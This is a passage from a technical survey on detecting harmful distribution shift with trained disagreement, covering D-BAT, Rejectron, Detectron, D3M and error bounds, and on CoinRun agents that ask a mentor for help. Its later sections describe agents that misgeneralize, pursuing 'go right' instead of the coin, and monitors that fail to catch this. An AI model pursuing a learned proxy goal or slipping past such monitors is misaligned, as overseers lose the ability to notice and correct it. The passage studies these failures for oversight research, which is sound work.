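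Scimeca and colleagues use generated images that break the correlations in the training data. A generator could in principle produce a cow in a desert, so nobody would need to collect photographs of one. But the ensemble would still learn to disagree only about the combinations the generator produced. If the generator always put the usual texture on each shape, the ensemble's members would still all make the same error on the fourth case in the table of colour, texture and shape.

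### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

The 2023 *CoinRun* paper compared its standard agent, which reached the coin on 59.13% of the shifted levels, with agents that used a method called concept extrapolation. The method searches for several reward functions that explain the labelled experience equally well. In CoinRun it found two, "get the coin" and "go right". A cautious version of the agent pursued both goals, and its lead over a baseline agent that only moved and jumped to the right was roughly double the standard agent's. Another version showed a person one high-reward situation for each goal and asked which was correct. With that single answer, its lead was more than four times the standard agent's. The standard agent led by 3.6 percentage points, so a lead four times as large corresponds to a success rate of about 70%.

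The agent received no rewards on the shifted levels, but it explored them before the test, with the coin already in random places. Those levels were its unlabelled target data, and the two goals that mattered called for different behaviour on them. The experiment therefore shows that a person can resolve an ambiguity with very little effort once the agent has found it. It does not test whether an agent would notice a moved coin if it had never encountered one while learning the two goals.

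### Warnings on data absent from diversification

Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of the head they selected. Benoit and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best head, assuming an oracle that always picks it. The CoinRun experiment measured success at the task. None of these figures shows how often an ensemble with all its members running would have raised an alarm.

Pagliardini and colleagues examined warnings on images that they had not used for diversification. They trained ensembles of four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data for D-BAT, then tested the networks on pictures from CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. An ordinary deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout both classified many of these pictures with over 90% confidence, even though the correct class was not among the possible answers. Most of the D-BAT ensemble's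 confidences were below 70%. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the deep ensemble.

This is evidence that trained disagreement can extend beyond the data used to produce it, but it does not fully test disagreement as an alarm. An alarm that went off below 70% confidence would have caught most of the CIFAR-100 pictures, but Pagliardini and colleagues do not report how many ordinary pictures it would also have flagged. The confidences are also averages, so some of the low values may not come from disagreement.

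The shift was also favourable to the method, because the unlabelled pictures and the CIFAR-100 pictures both showed objects from outside the five training classes. The networks may have learned to disagree about anything that did not look like one of those classes, a shortcut that harms D-BAT when the aim is to find better features. The same shortcut is useful for warning of a shift as long as the new inputs look unfamiliar, but a picture of a cow in the desert may look familiar.

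In a second experiment, pairs of networks learned to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues then tested them on artificial images of the form t × (image of a 1) + (1 − t) × (image of a 0), with t running from −1 to 2. The images are ordinary digits at t = 0 and t = 1 and blends between those values. Outside the range from 0 to 1, they resemble neither the training data nor the other digits. The ordinary ensembles were uncertain only about the blends near the boundary between the two classes. Outside the range, their members gave nearly the same confident answer in every training run. The D-BAT ensembles were uncertain there on average, but their level of uncertainty varied widely over 20 runs. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute this variation to the uncertainty being a by-product of diversity, since D-BAT does not train for uncertainty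 on such images and two networks can be diverse in many ways. A developer who trains one ensemble would not know whether it would give a warning.

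## Tests that train models to disagree on the deployment data itself

Diversification can fail when the inputs developers collect beforehand differ from those that arrive later. Developers can instead deploy an ordinary model, wait for a batch of unlabelled inputs, and then train a second model, the challenger, to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on as much of the new batch as possible. If the challenger can disagree on far more of the batch than of an equally large set of ordinary held-out inputs, the training data probably did not determine how to label the new inputs.

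The batch supplies the new inputs, so nobody has to guess what they will look like. Suppose the deployed model classifies animals by their background and the batch contains pictures of cows in the desert. A challenger that classifies by the animal itself fits the training data and disagrees with the deployed model on exactly those pictures, so its training objective favours that rule. An ordinary ensemble contains such a model only by luck, and DivDis finds one only if its target data included similar pictures.

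### Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proposed the first algorithm of this kind, Rejectron, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, summarize it and turn it into a practical test. Rejectron takes n labelled training examples and n unlabelled inputs from deployment. It first trains a base rule h that fits every training label, then searches the same class for a rule c that maximizes

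(share of new inputs on which c contradicts h) − (n + 1) × (share of training inputs on which c contradicts h).

Disagreeing with h on a single training input lowers c's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than c could gain by disagreeing with h on the whole batch. The best rule therefore always matches h on the training data. Rejectron sets aside the batch inputs where c disagrees with h, then searches for another rule that disagrees with h on the rest. It stops when the best score is no higher than a small tolerance. The final system gives h's answer wherever h and all the challengers agree, and gives no answer for any other input.

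In the vaccine store, suppose h rejects deliveries at 8 degrees or above, and a batch contains 40 deliveries at 4 degrees and 60 at 30 degrees. The rule "reject at 4 degrees or above" fits the old records and contradicts h on the first 40. No rule in the class can contradict h on the other 60, so the system classifies those and declines to classify the 40. The full version-space check would make the same decisions, but Rejectron searches for contradictions instead of listing every rule. Both methods would accept a frozen delivery, because no rule in the class would reject it.

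The guarantee covers any training distribution P and any deployment distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

(share of inputs from P that the system refuses) + (share of inputs from Q that it answers wrongly) ≤ ε,

provided n is large enough for the chosen ε and δ. If h were often wrong on the new inputs it still answers, the correct rule would itself be a challenger that fits all the training labels and contradicts h on those inputs, and the search would have continued. Refusals of ordinary inputs stay rare because every challenger matches h on all n training examples. Nothing limits refusals on Q, so after a large shift the system may refuse everything.

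The proof assumes two classes, error-free labels, a correct rule among those searched, and a training procedure that always finds the best rule. Each search also needs a data set of n² + n examples, or about 100 million if n is 10,000. Large neural networks can fit either label to almost any new input, so a challenger could eventually contradict the whole batch even if the distribution had not shifted.

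### Detectron

Detectron, a test by Ginsberg and colleagues, measures how often challengers can contradict the deployed model on the new batch after limited training, and compares that with how often they can do so on ordinary inputs after the same training. It is meant to detect only harmful shifts. For example, a small network trained on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees was about equally accurate at all tested angles from −5 to 85 degrees, so a batch of digits rotated by 50 degrees would be new but harmless. Challengers have the same architecture as the deployed model and train in the same way, so they should also generalize to such a batch and have difficulty contradicting the model on it.

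On training examples, a challenger minimizes the ordinary classification loss. On each new input x, it minimizes

−(1/(N − 1)) Σ log p(c), summed over every class c except f(x),

where N is the number of classes, f(x) is the deployed model's answer and p(c) is the challenger's probability for class c. This loss is lowest when the challenger gives f(x) no probability and divides it equally among the other classes. For a batch of 50, Ginsberg and colleagues multiply the loss by 1/51. They reason that contradicting all 50 inputs is then worth 50/51 of a point, less than getting one more training example right.

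Suppose a hospital wants to test a batch of 50 scans. Before deployment, its developers draw 50 ordinary scans that the model has not trained on, train up to five challengers in turn, and count the scans that at least one of them contradicts. They repeat this 100 times with different scans and random seeds. If 95 of the runs contradict at most 20 scans, 20 becomes the threshold. They then apply exactly the same procedure to the new batch, with each challenger trying to contradict only the scans that the earlier ones did not:

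| Challenger | Scans left to contradict | Newly contradicted | Total contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Second | 36 | 7 | 21 |
| Third | 29 | 4 | 25 |
| Fourth | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Fifth | 23 | 1 | 28 |

The total of 28 exceeds the threshold of 20, so the test raises an alarm. If the new scans came from the same distribution as the old ones, this would be another calibration run, with about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This false alarm rate is per batch, not per input.

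Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar pictures, where the deployed network's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second was a move to a new hospital in Camelyon17, which lowered accuracy from 93% to 81%. The third used heart disease records, training on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and testing on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the percentage of 100 random batches in which each method detected the shift, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The entropy versions use the uncertainty of the averaged prediction instead of counting disagreements.

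| Shift | Batch size | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Ordinary ensemble, entropy | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| | 20 | 40% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| | 50 | 74% | 68% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 10% | 14% | 97% | 97% |
| | 20 | 11% | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| | 50 | 13% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 2% | 13% | 24% | 45% |
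| | 20 | 0% | 32% | 57% | 88% |
| | 50 | 32% | 64% | 82% | 100% |

The Camelyon17 results are the strongest evidence for training models on the deployment batch. Ensemble members that differed only by chance hardly disagreed more at the new hospital than at the old ones, while challengers detected the shift from ten images. The heart disease comparison is harder to interpret because Detectron used decision trees there and the ordinary ensemble used neural networks. A simple classifier trained to tell old patients from new ones also detected that shift in 98% of batches of 50, but in only 15% of batches of ten. Such a classifier reacts to any difference in the inputs, whether or not it affects the answers.

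Detectron depends on stopping training early. In one experiment with batches of 100 pictures, ten training steps were enough to distinguish CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the gap in disagreement between the two sets was largest at around 50 steps. With much longer training, the challengers contradicted nearly everything in both sets, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when challengers contradict about half of the ordinary inputs. They also stop a challenger if its accuracy on ordinary validation data drops by more than 5%.

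### D3M and hospital records

Detectron needs the original training data and enough computing power to train new models after deployment. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the patient records used for training, and a small device may be unable to train models at all. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues propose a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (2025). D3M avoids both requirements by sampling alternative answers instead of training challengers.

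D3M's network extracts features from an input in the usual way, but its last layer produces a normal distribution for each class score instead of a single number. The deployed answer, ȳ, is the most probable class after averaging over these distributions. For a batch of m inputs, D3M draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. The disagreement rate of set k is

DisRate(k) = (1/m) × (number of inputs i for which ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ),

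where ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is its answer to input i. D3M keeps only the highest of the 5,000 rates, which stands in for the most contradictory challenger.

To set the threshold, the developers calculate this maximum for 1,000 random batches of ordinary held-out inputs. With a tolerated false alarm rate of 10%, the threshold is the value that only 10% of these maxima exceed. If the threshold is 12 contradictions out of 50, D3M raises an alarm for a new batch whose maximum is 17. After deployment, it needs only the network and the stored maxima.

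Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that sampling only the last layer limits diversity, and that most samples agree with the average prediction. To increase the variety, D3M can flatten the probabilities, and it draws each answer at random from them instead of taking the most probable class. If every sampled last layer gives a scan a 70% probability of showing a tumour, the layers agree, but a randomly drawn answer still contradicts "tumour" 30% of the time. D3M therefore responds to uncertainty that the samples share as well as to conflict between them. It would barely respond to a confident error that they all share, such as labelling a cow in the desert a camel with 99% confidence.

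The table gives D3M's average detection rates over ten runs.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Results were unreliable on small batches, with a standard deviation between runs of 33 percentage points for 50 heart disease inputs. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M's performance as comparable to Detectron's, but D3M was allowed false alarms on 10% of batches. The Detectron figures they cite match those from Ginsberg and colleagues' test, which allowed 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly to maximize detection of the shifts being tested. Developers cannot do this for an unforeseen shift, and D3M is reportedly sensitive to its settings. Nguyen and colleagues excluded runs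 with too many false alarms on ordinary data, but developers could apply the same check before deployment.

The most realistic test used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. The first experiment trained the model on earlier patients and monitored it in half-year periods from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly declined, even though these years included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a real change that nobody had planned as a test. D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the rival methods. The experiment therefore shows that D3M resists false alarms, but not that it can detect harmful changes.

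In the second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.82% died within the period. They then mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.82%. The model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best competing methods. Every method succeeded in this experiment, but such a large age difference would be easy to notice without comparing models.

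### What "provable" means for D3M

Nguyen and colleagues call D3M provable, but the theorems apply to an idealized version that searches every rule with a low training error. The real monitor replaces this search with random samples. The theory covers only two-class problems. It assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same after deployment and that the rules the model can represent include the correct one.

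Under these assumptions, if the deployed model's error rises, some rule that fits the training distribution must contradict the model more often than before, because the correct rule does. The argument for the converse, that extra disagreement means extra error, fails. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the two input distributions differ by at most κ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. They also require the disagreement between the deployed model and another rule to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate. But "these two rules disagree" is itself an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and no actual shift can meet the requirement. If κ is 0.1, for example, the theorem requires a rise of at least 0.2, but the largest possible rise is 0.1.

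An alarm therefore shows that the training data did not determine the correct answers for the new cases, but the deployed model may still be getting them right. For example, if 8 degrees is the correct threshold in the vaccine store, a batch of deliveries at 4 degrees will cause an alarm even though the deployed rule handles them all correctly.

The promise of few false alarms under harmless shifts has a similar limit. A shift counts as harmless only if no rule that fits the training distribution disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that when the class of rules is very flexible, most shifts don't meet this definition.

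They also describe a case in which the idealized monitor misses a harmful shift no matter how large the batch is. Suppose one rule disagrees with a poorly trained model on 10% of ordinary inputs and 5% of new ones, while another disagrees with it on 2% of ordinary inputs and 8% of new ones. The second rule reveals a real change, but the monitor raises no alarm because it compares only the highest rate on each set of inputs, 10% and 8%. This is less likely with a more accurate deployed model, because rules that fit the training data then can't disagree with it as much on ordinary inputs.

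### Bounding the error

An alarm gives no estimate of how many answers are wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a challenger to bound that number. They define the disagreement discrepancy between the deployed model h and another model h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = (disagreement on deployment data) − (disagreement on training-distribution data).

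If h′ is the correct rule y*, disagreement is simply error, so

error after deployment = error on ordinary data + Δ(h, y*).

Calculating Δ(h, y*) requires labels, but if a challenger has a discrepancy at least as large, substituting it gives an upper bound on the error on new data. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, and a challenger disagrees with it on 4% of ordinary inputs and 30% of new ones. The challenger's discrepancy is 26 points, so the deployed model's error on the new data is at most 31%, plus a correction for sample size.

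The bound is only "almost" provable because nobody can check that the challenger's discrepancy is large enough. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that a large enough discrepancy is plausible because training makes the challenger contradict h on the new data, whereas nobody chose the correct rule for that purpose. They also cite evidence that their class of challengers can represent good rules under varied shifts.

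The assumption can still fail badly. In the replication in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), the challenger was a new linear layer on top of the deployed network, whose other weights stayed fixed. If those weights preserve only a picture's background, the challenger cannot distinguish a cow in the desert from a camel there. Suppose the network misclassifies 1% of ordinary pictures and the new batch contains only cows in the desert. A challenger that matches the network on ordinary camels will also agree with it on these cows. Before the sample correction, the calculated error bound would stay near 1%, even though the true error was 100%.

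### A fault in the training loss

Even if the model class contains a good challenger, training may not find it. Disagreement is a count, which has no useful gradient, so developers minimize a smooth loss instead. Marchant and colleagues prove that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, so a challenger can minimize the loss perfectly, with unlimited data, and still not reach the largest possible discrepancy.

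Suppose there are ten classes, the two data sets carry equal weight, and a certain kind of input is twice as common in the new data as in the ordinary data. Contradicting the deployed model on this input raises the discrepancy, since it gains twice as much on the new data as it loses on the ordinary data. But Detectron's loss is lowest when the challenger gives the deployed model's answer a probability of one third and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes, at about 7% each. The deployed model's answer is still the most probable, so the challenger agrees with it.

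Marchant and colleagues replace the disagreement loss with −log(1 − p), where p is the challenger's probability for the deployed model's answer. This no longer rewards an even spread. In the example, p is still one third, but the other two thirds can go to a single class, which then becomes the most probable. An even spread would score just as well, however. They present the new loss as provably consistent, but if the challenger predicts its most probable class, as is usual, that claim seems to need a further condition on how the remaining probability is divided.

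In 130 combinations of shift and model, the new loss found the larger discrepancy almost 80% of the time. A larger discrepancy makes the error bound looser but safer, since underestimating the discrepancy can put the bound below the true error. With both losses, the true error still exceeded the bound more often than it should have when Marchant and colleagues asked for high confidence.

They also ran Detectron on the heart disease records with five grades of severity instead of two classes. The new loss raised the AUROC (here, the chance that a shifted batch scores higher than an ordinary one) from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 patients and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. All these losses are equivalent when there are only two classes, so the fault does not affect Detectron's earlier results on heart disease and Camelyon17.

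### Estimating accuracy from ordinary models

Developers can also estimate accuracy on a batch using models that were not trained to disagree. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks trained separately on the same data disagree on about as many new, ordinary inputs as each gets wrong. If the networks disagree on 8% of such inputs, developers can estimate, without labels, that each has an error rate of about 8%.

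They explain this by the calibration of the whole set of possible training runs. Suppose 80% of runs label certain pictures "cow" and 20% label them "camel", and 80% of these pictures really show cows. Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. A random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. Now suppose that, after a shift, only half of the pictures that split the runs this way show cows. The error rises to 50%, while disagreement stays at 32%.

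Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to correct for this in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. On many benchmarks, if you plot different networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points lie close to a straight line once both accuracies are suitably rescaled. They found that in these cases the agreement rates of pairs of networks also lie close to a line, and that the two lines are nearly the same. Developers can draw the agreement line without labels for the shifted data and use it to convert each network's known accuracy on ordinary data into an estimate for the shifted data. As a simplified example, if agreement falls by ten points for every pair, a network with 92% accuracy on ordinary data should have about 82% on the shifted data.

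The regularity has been observed in the networks and shifts tested so far, and it can fail when the networks share a shortcut. If every network classifies by background, they may agree as much as before on a batch of cows in the desert, and the estimated accuracy will stay high while the true accuracy falls sharply. *ODP-Bench* reports strong rank correlations for agreement-based prediction, but these measure the order of the predictions on particular benchmarks, so they don't rule out this failure. A challenger trained on the batch is more likely to expose the shortcut, because its training favors a rule that the ordinary networks did not learn.

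### Asking for labels after an alarm

After an alarm, developers still need to know whether the deployed model is wrong and what should replace it. They can use the challengers to choose which inputs to label first. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, Ginsberg and colleagues found that as they added challengers, the deployed model's accuracy rose on the pictures where every challenger still agreed with it. The model was therefore more likely to be wrong on the pictures where a challenger disagreed early.

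In the hospital example, a doctor could label ten of the 28 contradicted scans. If the deployed model is right on nine of them, the shift may be harmless, but if it is wrong on seven, the hospital should stop relying on it for such scans. The doctor should also label a random sample of the uncontradicted scans, because any errors the models share would be among them. If the deployed model were wrong on 20% of those scans, a random sample of ten would include at least one mistake about 89% of the time.

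These labels allow the same disambiguation that DivDis performs before deployment. With two classes, each label on an input where the models disagree matches either the deployed model's answer or the challenger's. But the challenger is often a poor replacement, because it was trained to contradict the deployed model rather than to be right. It might recognize the new hospital's staining method and reverse the deployed model's answer on every slide that has it. With more than two classes, any answer except the deployed model's satisfies the loss, so the challenger's choice is even weaker evidence of the right answer.

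Developers who want better candidates could train DivDis heads with the new batch as target data. This would solve the problem in the earlier example of colour, texture and shape, where the collected data never separated texture from shape. Once a batch contains objects on which texture and shape conflict, diversification can find both rules, and developers can use a few labels to choose between them. They would not need to foresee the conflict, but they would have to wait until it appeared in a deployment batch.

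### What a batch test cannot do

Waiting is acceptable if the system can hold its answers until the test finishes. A laboratory could hold the results of 50 routine scans overnight, train the challengers, and release the results only if the test raises no alarm. An emergency department or a moving vehicle has to act on each input as it arrives, so a batch test can prevent only later errors. Smaller batches shorten the wait, but Detectron's disagreement test missed the shift in 63% of batches of ten pictures from CIFAR-10.1 and 76% of batches of ten heart patients.

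Detectron's test can also miss a rare case because, like any batch count, it depends only on the total. Rejectron, under its strict assumptions, would refuse even a single cow in the desert.

A challenger cannot reveal a difference that its model class cannot represent. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points that a curved boundary separates into two classes. If the deployed model and the challengers can draw only straight lines, the challengers may be unable to contradict a wrong answer far from the training data. If they can draw very complicated curves, they can contradict even answers close to the training data, so harmless shifts cause alarms. Ginsberg and colleagues expect developers to notice when a class is too simple, because its models usually do badly on ordinary data as well. This fails when a shortcut works perfectly in training, as the background does for cows and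 camels.

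## Experiments on agents that can ask for help

An agent that plays a game or drives a car cannot wait for a batch test, and its own actions affect which inputs come next. A warning helps only if it arrives before an irreversible action and someone can then take over or tell the agent what to do. The most direct tests under goal misgeneralization used CoinRun, a game in which agents learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

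### Requests that came at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) believe their paper, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, is the first study of help requests under goal misgeneralization. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and a second agent, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places, to stand in for a human supervisor. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with a displaced coin. At each time step, the agent either chose its own action or asked for help, in which case the expert chose the action. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise.

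The study tested no ensemble. All its triggers monitored a single agent, so the results bear on disagreement only indirectly.

Five of the triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. One asked for help when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. The others used the entropy of the action probabilities, the probability of the action the agent had sampled, or the raw scores behind these probabilities. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the same quantities recorded on ordinary levels. With the 20th percentile, for example, the agent would ask for help on about 20% of ordinary steps.

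On levels where the coin had been moved, the agent still asked for help on a share of steps very close to the chosen percentile. That share would have risen if moving the coin had made the agent much less certain overall. A monitor that counted alarms over many levels would therefore have shown hardly any sign of the shift, even though the agent was running past its goal.

All five uncertainty triggers outperformed an agent that never asked for help, and they performed about equally well. That agent was easy to beat because the expert knew how to reach the coin, so almost any help was useful. In the individual runs that Trinh and colleagues examined, the agent asked most often at the far right wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of a level. An agent that has learned the rule "go right" can be confident of its next move until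 it reaches the wall, where the rule no longer applies.

Trinh and colleagues also tried a trigger that made the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step. At equal rates of asking, it clearly outperformed all five uncertainty triggers. They suspect that random requests did better because more of them came early in the level, when the expert could still guide the agent to the coin.

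Another kind of trigger used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns the smallest sphere enclosing the representations of familiar observations and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. One version used the screen image, and the other used the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The version with internal features did clearly better, but neither beat random requests. The detector's requests were spread over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between them and the appearance of the coin. They suggest that the image version did poorly because the coin covers very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

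### Why the agent did not notice the coin

Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the displaced-coin levels to find out how much better the timing could be. At each step, these policies decide only whether the original agent or the expert will act, and they learn from the reward. Developers could not use them against an unforeseen shift, because training them requires examples of that shift, but they show what a well-timed trigger could achieve. Both far outperformed every other trigger and even did better than the expert acting alone.

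One policy received the screen image and the other received the original agent's internal features. They asked for help at very different moments:

| Input to the policy | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with images had learned to ask about the coin. The policy with internal features asked more than twice as often when there was no coin, and tended to ask near ledges, where the agent must decide whether to jump and how far. The coin lay on a ledge in a sizable part of the training data, so asking there was a good strategy even for a policy that could not locate the coin.

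The policies were trained with the same algorithm on the same kind of levels, so the contrast suggests that the agent's features do not represent the coin. Training did not require the network to detect the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward.

This evidence is indirect, however. The features might contain a faint trace of the coin that was harder to learn from than the ledges, or an earlier layer might contain it. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether the coin is on the screen, but Trinh and colleagues do not report one.

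Missing features also cannot explain why Deep SVDD failed on images, because the images did contain the coin. The detector had no basis for treating a coin in a new place as more important than a new background pattern. The policy trained on images learned this priority from rewards on the shifted levels. A monitor for an unforeseen shift has no such rewards, so it could not determine which novelty matters even from a perfect record of what is on the screen.

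An ensemble could in principle avoid both problems if at least one member had learned to go for the coin, since that member would have to represent the coin.

### An ensemble in the same game

A follow-up study by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues, *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from an Expert* (2026), did test an ensemble. Plaut, a co-author of both studies, lists the paper as unpublished in his research agenda and reports there that neither the ensemble nor Deep SVDD did better than asking for help at random.

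The new study's random baseline differs from the 2024 one. It decides once, at the start of each level, whether to ask. A separate method, called Heuristic, asks with a fixed probability at every step and was one of the two best methods. The random baseline that the ensemble failed to beat was therefore the weaker of the two random methods.

Czempin and colleagues also let the supervisor, whom they call the mentor, now keep control after a request until the end of the level. This may explain why the trigger based on the agent's highest action probability, which had lost to random requests in 2024, was the other leading method. A single expert action at the right-hand wall achieves little if the agent then takes over again, but a mentor who stays in control can walk back to the coin.

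Plaut's account does not describe how many members the ensemble had, how they differed or how the study measured their disagreement. If the members were ordinary agents trained from different random seeds, the failure is unsurprising, because Langosco and colleagues had found the same misdirected behaviour across multiple seeds. An ensemble deliberately trained to include both "get the coin" and "go right" would be a different test. The differences between methods were also small in absolute terms. Average returns in Plaut's chart range from about 8.2 to 9.6, including those of the agent without help and the expert.

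Plaut and his co-authors suggest that established detection methods failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than detection research usually studies. Plaut adds that none of the methods had more than moderate success.

The success of Heuristic does not show that it detected anything. If an agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked within t steps is

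1 − (1 − q)ᵗ.

With q at 0.5%, the chance that the agent has asked for help at least once is 22% after 50 steps and 92% after 500. An agent that happens to run into the coin usually finishes without asking, while one that is stuck at the wall almost always asks eventually. In effect, the agent asks for help when it is taking too long. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall instead of the coin is harmless in CoinRun.

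He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. With that change and a wall 50 steps away, Heuristic with q at 0.5% would ask in time in only 22% of levels. To ask in time in 95% of levels, it would need a q of about 6%, and it would then also ask in 95% of ordinary levels that take 50 steps. A trigger that responds only to elapsed time cannot do better, because elapsed time doesn't indicate whether the coin has been moved.

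### Earlier experiments with ensembles

The older results were more encouraging, and they came from a different kind of shift. In imitation learning, a novice learns to copy an expert's actions. Its small errors can lead it into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by adding data from the novice's own runs to the training set. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) used an ensemble of networks to decide when it is safe to let the novice act during this process. They report that their method was safer and learned faster than other versions of DAgger on a simulated pendulum and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

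*CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses the method as its baseline, gives the rule in full. The novice may act in state s only if

|a − ā(s)| ≤ Δ and σ(s) ≤ σ₀,

where a is the expert's action, ā(s) is the average of the members' actions, σ(s) is their standard deviation, and Δ and σ₀ are thresholds. Suppose three members want to steer 9, 10 and 11 degrees to the left, and the expert would steer 5 degrees to the right. The members' standard deviation is only about 0.8 degrees, so a rule based on disagreement would probably let them act. The comparison with the expert shows a gap of 15 degrees and stops them.

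The rule can therefore catch shared errors, but only because the expert supplies an action at every time step. That is reasonable during training, but after deployment it would mean constant supervision, which requests for help are meant to avoid.

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied agents that train on a few levels and then get one attempt at each new one. In a small grid with a goal and a square of lava, ordinary agents still walked into the lava on some new maps, even after training on 1,000 others. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced these failures. In one example, a single network would have walked into the lava, but the average of all nine avoided it without anyone having to step in.

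The same remedy did little in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only danger. Five agents acting by majority vote or by averaging fell in about as often as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested whether the ensemble could at least predict a fall and call for a person. Each member estimates how much future reward to expect, and the trigger combines the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates:

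U = αμ + βσ.

If all five members predict a reward of 3, μ is 3 and σ is 0. If three predict 5 and two predict 0, μ is still 3 but σ is about 2.4, so a trigger that includes σ can distinguish the two situations.

On 1,000 new levels, adding σ improved the prediction of a fall one step ahead for agents trained on ten levels. It helped less for agents trained on 25 levels, and also when the trigger had to predict a fall within ten steps. The weaker result at ten steps matters because a CoinRun agent cannot change course in mid-air. It falls into the lava a few steps after it jumps, so a one-step warning usually comes after the agent has taken off. Kenton and colleagues measured only the quality of the predictions, and no person intervened in the game.

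The new levels came from the same random generator as the training levels, and the coin was still on the right. The agents had seen too few examples, but the rules and the goal were unchanged. Disagreement of this kind should shrink as training covers more levels, and the smaller benefit at 25 levels is consistent with that. However, if the coin is always at the end, adding training levels will not rule out a learned rule such as "go right".

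### Comparing whole plans in a car

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, compared complete plans before the car carried them out. They trained several models on recordings of expert drivers. Given a scene, each model scores a possible path by how likely an expert would be to drive it. The disagreement about a path y is the variance of these scores across the ensemble,

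u(y) = Var[log q(y | x, θ)],

where x is the observed scene, θ stands for the parameters of one member, and q is the probability density that member gives to the path.

The scores also guide the choice of path. In the cautious version of the method, the car takes the path whose lowest score is highest. A made-up scene with three members shows how this works:

| Path | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lowest score | Variance |
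|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Swerve right | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Slow down | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0.2 |

Member 1 would swerve left and member 2 would swerve right. The cautious rule slows the car down, because no member assigns that a very low probability. An adaptive version of the method queries an expert driver only when the members' uncertainty is too great for any path to look safe, and it learns from the reply while in use.

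On recorded scenes from Boston, the average distance between the predicted and actual paths was 3.29 with the cautious rule, compared with 3.64 for an earlier method that used one model. This measures the quality of the chosen paths, not of any alarm. Filos and colleagues also built CARNOVEL, a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar driving scenes, and report that their methods outperformed all the baselines on it. They claim only that the method can detect and recover from "some distribution shifts".

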